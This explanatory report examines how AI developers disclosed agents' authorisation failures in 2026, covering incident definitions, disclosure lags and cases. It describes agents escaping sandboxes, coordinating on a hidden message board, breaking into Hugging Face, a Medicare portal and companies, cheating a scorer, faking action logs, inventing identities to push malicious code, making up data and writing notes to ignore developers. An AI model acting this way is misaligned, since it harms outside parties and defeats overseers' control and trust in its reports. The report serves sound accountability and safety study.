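# Competition among AI developers and how they disclose the failures of their agents

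## What is an authorisation failure, and what can a developer disclose about one?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or an account. An authorisation failure is an action by an agent that its operator, or the owner of the system it touched, had not permitted. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 such actions between July and October 2026, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive of the security firm Mitiga. Mitiga's own tally is more than 80. About half of the disclosed cases reached an outside party. The four companies differed in how soon they disclosed the failures, whom they told first and how much they explained.

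All four are frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level available. OpenAI makes the GPT models, Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini, and Meta, which owns Facebook, trains its own models. Microsoft and xAI also build advanced models, and in May 2026 both agreed, along with Google, to let US government testers examine unreleased ones (Gold, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, 2026). These firms compete for customers, above all businesses that pay for access to a model and could switch to a rival's. They also compete for capital, because chips and data centres are expensive. Google and Meta can use advertising profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic need outside investors. All of them recruit from the same small pool of researchers. Each also wants the technical lead, so a delay of even a few weeks matters.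 When the White House settled on a voluntary 30-day government preview of new models, after considering 90 days, the venture capitalist and former White House adviser David Sacks welcomed the change, saying "In the AI race, every day counts" (Federal News Network, *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives*, 2026).

### How an agent gets its permissions

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when ordinary software, which engineers call scaffolding or a harness, acts on that text. The model writes a request, for instance to open a web page, and the scaffolding carries it out and returns the result. The model then writes its next request, and this repeats until the task ends or someone stops it.

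An agent's permissions come from several sources. The operator, the person or firm that runs the agent, writes instructions that set the task and sometimes its limits. The operator also gives the agent credentials. Saul (2026), who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, lists execution roles (bundles of rights that a cloud service attaches to a running program), API keys (long passwords that one program presents to another), service accounts (accounts with no human user behind them) and delegation tokens (passes that let a program act for someone else). Network settings determine which addresses the agent can reach.

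Credentials and network settings determine what an agent can do, but they are a poor guide to what it is authorised to do, because people configure access loosely or by mistake. A hotel guest whose key card happens to open another room has no right to enter it. Security engineers try to prevent this mismatch with least privilege, the practice of granting only the access that a task needs.

An agent's action needs permission from both its operator and the owner of any system it affects. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes cases that show why. The operator of an internal OpenAI model had explicitly told it to post its results only to the messaging service Slack. The model spent about an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed-off environment in which it ran, so that it could post to the public site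 GitHub. In Anthropic's cases, the prompt said that Claude had no internet access and set no boundaries on what it could touch, but a configuration error had left a live connection open. Claude got into the production systems of three organisations. Its instructions had not forbidden this, but the organisations had never agreed to it, so these were also authorisation failures.

### An invented example

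Suppose a developer wants to know how well a new model handles paperwork. A tester puts a practice copy of a state agency's housing-support application on a test server, makes up an applicant, and instructs the agent to fill in and submit the practice form. This is an evaluation, a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Developers often run evaluations before release and with some safeguards switched off. The practice page has a broken button. After trying it a few times, the agent searches the web for the form's title, finds the agency's live form, and submits the made-up details there, which puts a false application in the agency's queue. It then reports the task complete.

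The agent needed no stolen password. The live form is open to anyone with a browser, and the test machine had an internet connection. But the tester had allowed only the practice form, and the agency invites applications from people who want housing support. (The example is not far-fetched: TechRadar counts US State Department forms and an Australian Medicare portal among the outside systems that agents affected.)

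Small changes to the story would change its classification. If the agent had filled in the live page but not submitted it, the event would be a near miss, something that could have caused harm or a breach but did not. If the tester had written only "complete the housing form", the failure would be due at least as much to the instructions as to the model. If a prankster had hidden instructions on the web page for visiting agents to submit the form, an outsider would have caused the failure.

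### What US agencies count as a control incident

The nearest thing to an official vocabulary is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices that the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) published on 16 October. "Super intelligence" in the title means artificial intelligence. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that a recent executive order tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence".

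NIST, NSA and CISA define an SI control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed those measures to define the scope of the task or maintain human oversight. An incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it need not affect anyone outside the firm or involve hacking. For example, an unauthorised payment or an unauthorised message to a stranger can qualify. A control near miss is an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

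The housing form fits the guidance's definition if one false application counts as "significant". The agencies leave a common severity score to future work and advise each organisation to set its own criteria, so two developers could classify the same event differently in good faith. The agencies' wording also varies. In a press release of 20 October, the NSA (2026) described control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. An agent that broke out of its sandbox but affected nothing outside it would meet the definition in the guidance but arguably not the one in the press release.

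Other writers classify events by harm. Wei and Heim (2025), who studied reporting in nine safety-critical US industries for *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define an "incident" as any event that caused harm or could have, and a near miss as an incident that caused none. The sandbox escape is a near miss under that definition, though the three agencies can count it as a full incident. Wei and Heim found no consensus definition as of July 2025, and the October guidance is voluntary, so a count of a firm's "incidents" means little to a reader who doesn't know which definition the firm used.

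NIST, NSA and CISA leave out actions that an attacker caused, which they class as instructed. They call an action "uninstructed" only when neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. An attacker can direct an agent through prompt injection, which means planting text that the agent reads and follows as an order, or through a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone builds into a model and triggers later.

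Control incidents are treated separately because the AI system is their source, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target. When an agent does damage because of a prompt injection attack, security teams already have methods for finding the attacker, closing the entry point and screening what the agent reads. When an agent strays without being attacked, its training, instructions and containment need to be examined. The National Law Review's test is whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. NIST is considering a similar division in its revised guidance, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, with one part for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

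TechRadar's contributor calls the exclusion a blind spot, which seems right from the housing agency's side, since the agency receives the false application either way. The complaint is weaker against guidance written mainly for training and evaluation. But the exclusion also affects disclosure. Someone has to read what the agent read before it acted to tell whether it followed a prankster's hidden text or improvised, and the developer usually holds that record.

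### Who hears about a failure, and what they can learn

The housing agency needs to know which application is false, when it arrived, and whether the agent left anything else behind. According to the National Law Review's summary, the October guidance advises developers to notify every party whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including parties that were not its final target. It also advises developers to share timelines and transcripts with those parties' responders.

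The law requires some reports. NIST and the NSA also invite developers to voluntarily report control incidents and near misses, and ask them to focus on what the agent did without authorisation and why. According to Wei and Heim, a reporting system can serve learning or accountability but rarely serves both, because firms will volunteer less if they expect to be fined for what they disclose.

The public includes customers, researchers, journalists, rival developers and whoever runs the next system that an agent might wander into. The agencies recommend sharing details with them, where appropriate, "as early as feasible", in the wording that The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports. Both qualifiers leave room for judgement. A developer could give the housing agency a complete log and give the public one line in a system card, the document that a developer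 publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. An incident report, a published account of one particular failure, has room for much more:

| Item | In the form example | What it lets a reader judge |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | When the agent submitted the form, and when the developer noticed | How long the failure ran unseen |
| Model and version | An unreleased model, some safeguards off | Whether customers already use the same model |
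| Instructions given | The tester's prompt, word for word | Whether the agent disobeyed or the tester was vague |
| Permissions | Open internet access, no agency credentials | Whether the agent broke a barrier or met none |
| Root cause | A broken button, an open connection, a model that treated the live form as a substitute | Whether the failure could recur elsewhere |
| Harm | One false application and a clerk's lost hour | How serious the event was |
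| Transcripts | The agent's requests, the replies and its recorded reasoning | Whether the developer's summary is fair |
| Fixes | A block on outside addresses | Whether the remedy matches the cause |
| Outside review | An auditor with access to the full log | How far one must take the developer's word |

Instructions and transcripts matter more than their place in the table suggests. IST asked how the prompts in the summer's evaluations were worded, since without them an outsider cannot tell whether a failure came from the model's behaviour or from a badly drawn limit. Transcripts matter because a developer may be unable to reproduce the event. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports this difficulty from a NIST workshop in May 2026, noting that AI systems can give different outputs under similar conditions. A developer may have good reason to withhold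 parts of a transcript that contain personal data or reveal a way into a system its owner has not yet repaired, but such reasons apply less often to a prompt.

The affected party also has evidence in its server log, which records what arrived, independently of anything the agent wrote about itself. But developers have no agreed template for publishing the log evidence together with the agent's own account. IST found that the summer's disclosures varied in detail and asked what a standard form should look like. Participants at the NIST workshop also wanted common formats.

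### Three delays from one event

"How long did the company take?" has several correct answers. The discovery lag is the time from an event to the developer's recognising it. The notification lag is the time from that recognition to the developer's telling the affected party, and the publication lag is the time from the same recognition to the developer's first public statement. With invented dates for the housing form:

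| Lag | Starts | Ends | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 1 March: the agent submits the live form | 10 April: an engineer reading old logs recognises what happened | 40 |
| Notification | 10 April | 16 April: the developer writes to the agency | 6 |
| Publication | 10 April | 9 June: the developer publishes an incident report | 60 |

The notification and publication lags overlap, so the sum of all three lags is meaningless. The agency learned of the false application 46 days after the event, and the public learned of it after 100 days. The developer can truthfully say that it told the agency within six days of finding out, and a newspaper can truthfully write that the public learned more than three months after the event.

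Published figures mix these measures. TechRadar lists together 72 days for Anthropic, 84 for OpenAI and roughly four months for Google, but these figures cannot be used to rank the three firms because they cover different periods. Anthropic's 72 days are a discovery lag, the time a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police went undetected. OpenAI's 84 days run from a breach in Australia to the company's notice, so they include both a discovery lag and a notification lag. Google's four months run from a breach in May to the company's confirmation of it.

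A long discovery lag may leave an affected party with nothing to examine, because organisations commonly keep audit logs for about 90 days, according to the same article. Legal deadlines do not necessarily shorten the lag. The UK's rule on personal data breaches, for example, gives an organisation 72 hours to report a breach where feasible, but IBTimes UK's *What To Do After a Cyberattack* notes that this period begins when the organisation becomes aware of the breach, so a firm that looks less hard for breaches has a later deadline.

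Recognition is also the hardest of these dates for an outsider to check. Suppose an automated monitor had flagged the housing form on 3 March but nobody opened the alert until 10 April. If the alert counts as recognition, the discovery lag falls from 40 days to two, and the notification lag rises from six days to 44.

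## What did OpenAI disclose about its agents' intrusions, and when?

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced this on 21 July. But OpenAI's technical report of 26 August lists earlier dates when its employees noticed agents misbehaving in much the same way, so whether OpenAI disclosed the problem quickly depends on how much those employees recognised at the time.

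### What employees noticed before the attack

The agents worked in sandboxes, many without internet access. So that they could install software, OpenAI let them use an internal server that kept copies of software packages. The server ran a program called Artifactory and had its own internet connection. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the server asking for it. Other agents found notes like this and began answering them, and the server became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. By 26 May some had also found a way to reach the internet through the server. Around that time an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access.

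Also on 26 May, agents doing unrelated work found already public login tokens belonging to Hugging Face users and used them to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July attack, but it was still an authorisation failure involving Hugging Face more than six weeks before that attack.

On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They saw that agents were using the package server both as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents continued for another week, until their traffic brought the server down on 4 July. The next day responders opened a security incident, found signs of an administrator-level compromise and took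 the server offline. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog about a flaw in Artifactory, a program JFrog makes, and on 7 July it restarted its cyber evaluations. Agents had internet access again on 8 July.

OpenAI says the message board and its significance were not apparent to the leaders who handled the 5 July incident. The on-call responders had identified the board on 27 June, so OpenAI's account can be true only if their finding had not reached those leaders eight days later. OpenAI admits weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings. It wrote in the technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but wrote "should have" in a summary with the same date, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI now expects anyone who receives one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.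 On 27 June the responders confirmed that the alert was real and let the run continue, though OpenAI might not have classed that alert as one of the most severe.

US Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an investigation on 9 September, accused OpenAI of knowing that its agents were misbehaving and letting the evaluations continue. He cited an independent review by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. However, MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* points out that the review mainly covered 7 to 13 July and did not determine when OpenAI became aware of the misbehaviour. OpenAI's own entry for 27 June supports Hawley better, because it is evidence that on-call staff knew of the agents' unauthorised activity inside OpenAI's network, though not that anyone foresaw an attack on another company.

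Employees may also have given more general warnings. Two employees told senior managers by email that OpenAI was not monitoring its models adequately during tests, according to Sözcü's *OpenAI'da yapay zeka güvenliği ihmal edildi*, which relays a New York Times report. They said no additional safeguards followed.

If the 27 June finding counts as recognition of a control incident, OpenAI took much longer than a day to publish that incident. It first described the message board publicly on 5 August, 39 days after the finding, and the alert appears in the report of 26 August, 60 days after the finding.

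### The attack and the first statement

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its users. They ran their own code on 41 servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it, and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

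On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on the package server. Responders investigating it found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and on 20 July they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence. The same day, OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own agents were probably responsible.

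Counted from 11 July, the discovery lag was nine days, and OpenAI notified Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. These are good response times, but the attack was already public and Hugging Face had evidence pointing to OpenAI. The company could hardly have hidden its role for long, so the one-day publication lag is weak evidence of how fast it publishes when nobody else knows about an incident.

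On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) published *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*. It named the victim and one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, and described the other as "an even more capable pre-release model". OpenAI said that it had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and that the models had escaped through a previously unknown flaw in third-party software. It called these findings preliminary. It did not mention the message board, the 27 June alert or the 5 July security incident, although its staff had handled the alert and the incident within the previous month.

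OpenAI also used the statement to invite security teams to apply for access to its cyber models. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the statement was "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". The statement's title and the invitation partly support his view. Still, if OpenAI had mainly wanted good publicity, it would have had little reason to name its own commercial model in the first version.

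### What the later accounts added and corrected

Journalists and other companies pressed OpenAI for more details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the incident at a round table on 23 July, and that the next day a spokesperson promised a technical report without giving a date. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, wrote on 25 July that he had asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack for the industry to study.

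On 28 July, OpenAI updated its account to say that the "pre-release model" was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. The original wording could easily have led customers to expect the model to go on sale soon. OpenAI also named Artifactory as the software with the flaw. Most importantly, it disclosed that during the same incident its models had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and a few more accounts in other evaluations. Its first statement had mentioned no outside party but Hugging Face. In its 29 July update, OpenAI added nothing about the attack itself but announced that the security firm CrowdStrike was checking its findings and that METR and Redwood would publish their own assessment.

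Hugging Face published its post-mortem on 29 July as well, four weeks before OpenAI's. In a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, OpenAI staff described the message board, traced it back to May and showed some of the agents' messages.

The 37-page technical report of 26 August ends with a table of dated events. Most of its new information concerned OpenAI's own conduct, including the late-May observation, the decision of 27 June and the restart of 7 July. It also gave a fuller account of the damage inside OpenAI. On 19 July agents gained control of part of the company's cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* highlighted. OpenAI added in the summary post that it had not been running its chain-of-thought monitors on these evaluations. Those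 monitors check the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI's account of the agents' motive also needed correcting. In July it wrote that the models had been trying to obtain the test's solutions from Hugging Face. METR and Redwood found that, within hours of finding one another on the message board, the agents could already produce an answer to any task. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept answers they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI's summary is broadly consistent with this. It says that most agents already had the right answer but believed the scorer would also check how they had found it. The scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their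 scores. The correction matters for judging the models because an agent that works to deceive its scorer poses a different problem from one that looks up answers. METR also found that the agents had explored ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts it examined contained some successfully faked entries, though it called the faking small in scale.

OpenAI's technical report still left out the prompt that its researchers had given the agents, and OpenAI did not respond when Forlini asked about it, according to her Fortune article *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). She also found no code in the report and none of the messages that OpenAI had shown at Black Hat. Hugging Face's post-mortem was a few pages shorter but included both code and evidence from its systems.

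The complaint about messages is fair to the technical report but not to the summary post OpenAI published the same day, which quotes more than a dozen fragments of the agents' messages and reasoning. The missing prompt is a more serious omission. OpenAI had written in July that the evaluation prompts models to pursue advanced attacks along complex paths, but that description doesn't show whether the prompt also set limits. A hint comes from one published fragment, in which an agent reasoned that its instructions asked it to exploit a target and that Hugging Face was not that target. So at least one agent understood the task to have limits, and it went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to.

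Hawley objected that OpenAI had redacted important details about the main model. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI had reported the attack to the EU's AI Office, which also judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an inquiry.

### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began searching its records of past training and evaluation runs for similar behaviour. Among other things, it found a previously unnoticed intrusion into Australian government systems from three weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

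An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then gained access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that an Australian minister released on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion internally by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. It said its review had found no evidence of access to patient-level records.

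Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the intrusion to 18 June, 84 days before the notification on 10 September. That period includes both the time OpenAI took to discover the intrusion and the time it then took to give notice. The documents show that the team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, so the notification lag was at least 29 days. The 29-day figure is the better measure of OpenAI's candour, because the 84 days also reflect how well its monitoring worked.

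The usual count of 84 days is about a day too long because it dates the intrusion from a time zone where it was still 18 June, but dates the email in Australian time. By Australian time, the agent got in at around four or five in the morning on 19 June, and the email arrived about 83 days later, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11 July | 18 June |
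| OpenAI recognises it | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the affected party | 20 July | 10 September |
| OpenAI's first public statement | 21 July | 24 September, Australian time |
| Discovery lag | 9 days | Up to 55 days |
| Notification lag | Same day | At least 29 days |
| Publication lag | 1 day | At least 43 days |

OpenAI emailed an inbox where the public can report security problems to the agency. The message was five paragraphs long, according to *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a post on Bot Mutiny, a blog that draws on reporting by the Guardian and others. Staff checked the inbox once a day and began dealing with the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email, and Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September.

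The government was responsible for much of that further delay, but the form of the email may have contributed to it. OpenAI presented the email as a notice of a "security vulnerability", the kind of message that such an inbox exists to receive, and disclosed only further down that an OpenAI model had already used the flaw to read internal files. On 14 September the agency's head of information security was still telling colleagues about "a potential vulnerability".

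OpenAI had at least one better channel for disclosing the intrusion. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, 20 days after the security team had documented the intrusion, but did not raise it, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, citing Guardian Australia. Altman may not have known about the intrusion by then.

Albanese made the breach public in New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia). According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he said he was deeply disappointed by the delay and that an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach. OpenAI then confirmed that its models had taken unintended actions on several Australian government websites while looking up answers. Information Age describes messages in which government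 staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready, so both sides were managing the timing of the disclosure for part of September.

OpenAI later apologised. It said it had wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing that the response had not been good enough and that OpenAI should have informed the affected parties much earlier. Kwon also said he did not think anyone had used AI to write the email. Guardian Australia then learned that OpenAI's legal and security teams had used AI for some of the wording and formatting, and that people had checked the final text.

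### The account widens in September

OpenAI was already under pressure over its agents' edits to a wiki when the Medicare case became public. On 4 September Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the edits for weeks and had kept them quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. OpenAI confirmed the wiki case the next day. A spokesperson denied that the company's lawyers had discouraged an investigation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

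OpenAI's defence was that it had classified the two cases differently. In a post that SiliconANGLE quotes, the company wrote that it had historically treated misalignment, in which a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend, "largely as a research question". It reported research findings in papers and system cards, which come out when the work or the model is ready, but it handled a security breach at another company through incident response, which is much faster.

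This explanation is plausible for May and June, when the misbehaviour looked like a finding about models in training. It also helps explain how one team could see the message board and another could handle the damage to the server without either knowing everything that had happened. It explains the Medicare case less well, because members of the security team documented that intrusion, and they did so after the Hugging Face attack had shown OpenAI what such behaviour could lead to.

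In the same post, OpenAI wrote that it was past time to define standards for when and how it shares misalignment incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. The Next Web objected that OpenAI had already signed an EU code of practice with reporting deadlines.

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, which Fried and Sabin (2026) described for Axios in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*. The earliest dated from the previous October. In one, an unreleased model kept summaries for its own later use and wrote instructions in them to ignore its developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 summaries with such instructions. In another, a model that needed earnings data searched public code for leaked access keys and tried to use disposable email accounts. When it still could not get the data, it made some up. In a third, cooperating agents uploaded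 a workbook to public file-hosting services, although their instructions were to use only local files.

The Medicare intrusion was not among the six, even though OpenAI had emailed Services Australia six days earlier. The reporting process that OpenAI announced the same day may explain the omission. Any employee may now flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams place it on one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases that involve third parties will generally take longer, and OpenAI set no deadline for them. The fixed deadlines therefore apply mainly to cases with no outside victim. OpenAI may issue an initial notice before an investigation ends, and employees can appeal to senior leaders if colleagues overrule them. Those provisions might have shortened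 the wait in Australia, but OpenAI still makes the decision about disclosure.

Contacts with US government sites also became public, including the State Department forms that TechRadar counts. On 1 October OpenAI announced that it had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity. That figure covers notices sent by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reported that the recipients include four Australian government bodies. OpenAI was still reviewing roughly 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data and had warned that this could take months, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026).

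The 100 organisations received notices about "misaligned agent activity", which by OpenAI's description includes cases in which models only used the internet in unintended ways, so agents may not have broken into all 100. OpenAI still regards Hugging Face as the most serious case it has found.

### OpenAI's reasons for waiting

OpenAI's main explanation for the delay in Australia is that its investigation was unfinished, which has some merit. The government would first want to know whether the agent had seen patients' records, and notifying it before OpenAI could answer might have caused considerable needless alarm. The security team was also working through billions of runs and had many other organisations to assess.

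The timing of OpenAI's disclosures about Hugging Face is evidence against this. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public a day later, more than five weeks before publishing its technical report. The 21 July statement left much out and described one model misleadingly, but OpenAI corrected it within a week, with no obvious harm to Hugging Face. A similar preliminary notice to Services Australia in mid-August would have given the agency time to examine its records. If the agency kept its logs for 90 days, which TechRadar describes as common, those for 18 June would have expired on 16 September, six days after the email arrived and one day after staff confirmed the flaw.

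The need to keep quiet about unpatched flaws is a better reason, but it covers less of what OpenAI withheld. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, the company first validates a flaw it has found in someone else's software and usually makes it public only with the maintainer's consent. That fits what it did in July, when it left the name of the package server's software out of the first statement and added it a week later. It did not need to hold back the rest of the statement in the meantime. It could also have described the 27 June alert without naming any flaw.

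In the Medicare case, the argument supports the opposite conclusion. The portal belonged to Services Australia, so the agency was both the victim and the one that had to fix the flaw. Confidentiality was a reason not to tell the public, but the agency could not begin the repair until OpenAI told it about the flaw. Services Australia confirmed the flaw 34 days after OpenAI's security team documented it.

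## How did Anthropic, Meta and Google report their own cases?

Prompted by OpenAI's statement of 21 July, Anthropic began searching transcripts of its own cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July for runs in which Claude had reached the internet from a supposedly sealed environment. It found possible cases that day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude had got into the systems of three organisations. On 27 July it notified those organisations and Irregular, the contractor whose test environment Claude had been using. Anthropic gave these dates in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July.

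Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found intrusions in six, four of which hit the same organisation. It dated the earliest to April, so the longest discovery lag was between 85 and 114 days. The notification lag was three days, including a weekend, and the publication lag was six days. The two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, and it was still trying to contact the third when it published.

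These lags are better evidence of candour than OpenAI's one-day publication lag in the Hugging Face case, because none of Anthropic's victims had gone public and Anthropic could probably have stayed silent for some time.

### What the first report described, and what came later

The three incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve hidden data. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. Claude used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's infrastructure.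 In the third, an unreleased research model could not reach its assigned target, looked for alternatives online and broke into another company's application.

The July report was detailed for something Anthropic wrote within a week. It named the models and the contractor, summarised the prompts, and described how each model had reasoned about whether its target was real. But it left out at least one serious consequence. It mentioned only the stolen credentials and the access to the database. In a much longer assessment on 9 September, Anthropic added that Opus 4.7 had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic may have told the affected company about the deletions privately.

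The September assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic's July search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR, which had also reviewed OpenAI's case. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. Anthropic found no other case as serious.

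The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* dates the discovery of the fourth incident to August. If that is right, Anthropic already knew of it when it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) on 31 August. That post discusses the three July incidents and a UK case at length, but not the January one. Anthropic may have wanted to finish the larger scan first, but its readers had an incomplete count for at least nine days.

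Anthropic also appears to have released a transcript later than it promised. On 30 July it said it would release a lightly redacted transcript of the malicious-package run within a week. On 9 September, about five weeks after that deadline, it wrote that it was releasing the transcript, though it may have released a copy earlier. It withheld the other transcripts to protect the affected organisations.

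### The UK institute's case

The next report about Claude came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. On 28 July AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped the evaluation within about an hour. AISI had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. According to its *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the test in ten of those runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

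In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI published its report on 4 August, seven days after detecting the activity, and had told GitHub, which hosted the project, beforehand. Anthropic responded that day with a statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), that the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about evaluating agents safely. The statement emphasised how people test models. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in which Anthropic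 examined its own model's part in the incident, appeared on 23 October, 80 days after AISI's report. AISI published its own alignment investigation the same day.

AISI had already described the events, so the delay did less harm than it otherwise might have. But for nearly three months, the public relied mainly on the tester for an account of what a commercial developer's model had done.

### A police tip and 20 visa applications

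Anthropic had meanwhile widened its search from cyber evaluations to tests where it had deliberately given Claude internet access. It reported the results on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The cases fell into four groups: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on Claude's browsing tool. Anthropic considered all of them much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

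In one case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide. It filled in the tip form, claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene. The page had described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The police system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators.

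Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The discovery lag was 72 days, the notification lag nine and the publication lag 11. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Nearly all of that delay was in detection, so the complaint is mainly about Anthropic's monitoring. Still, Anthropic took three times as long to report one web form submission to an easily identified police department as it took to report the July intrusions. It was handling several lower-severity cases at once, which may account for some of the difference.

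The police made the tip public hours before Anthropic did. CNA's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website* shows that the police already knew Anthropic planned to publish that day, so their statement did not force the company to disclose the tip.

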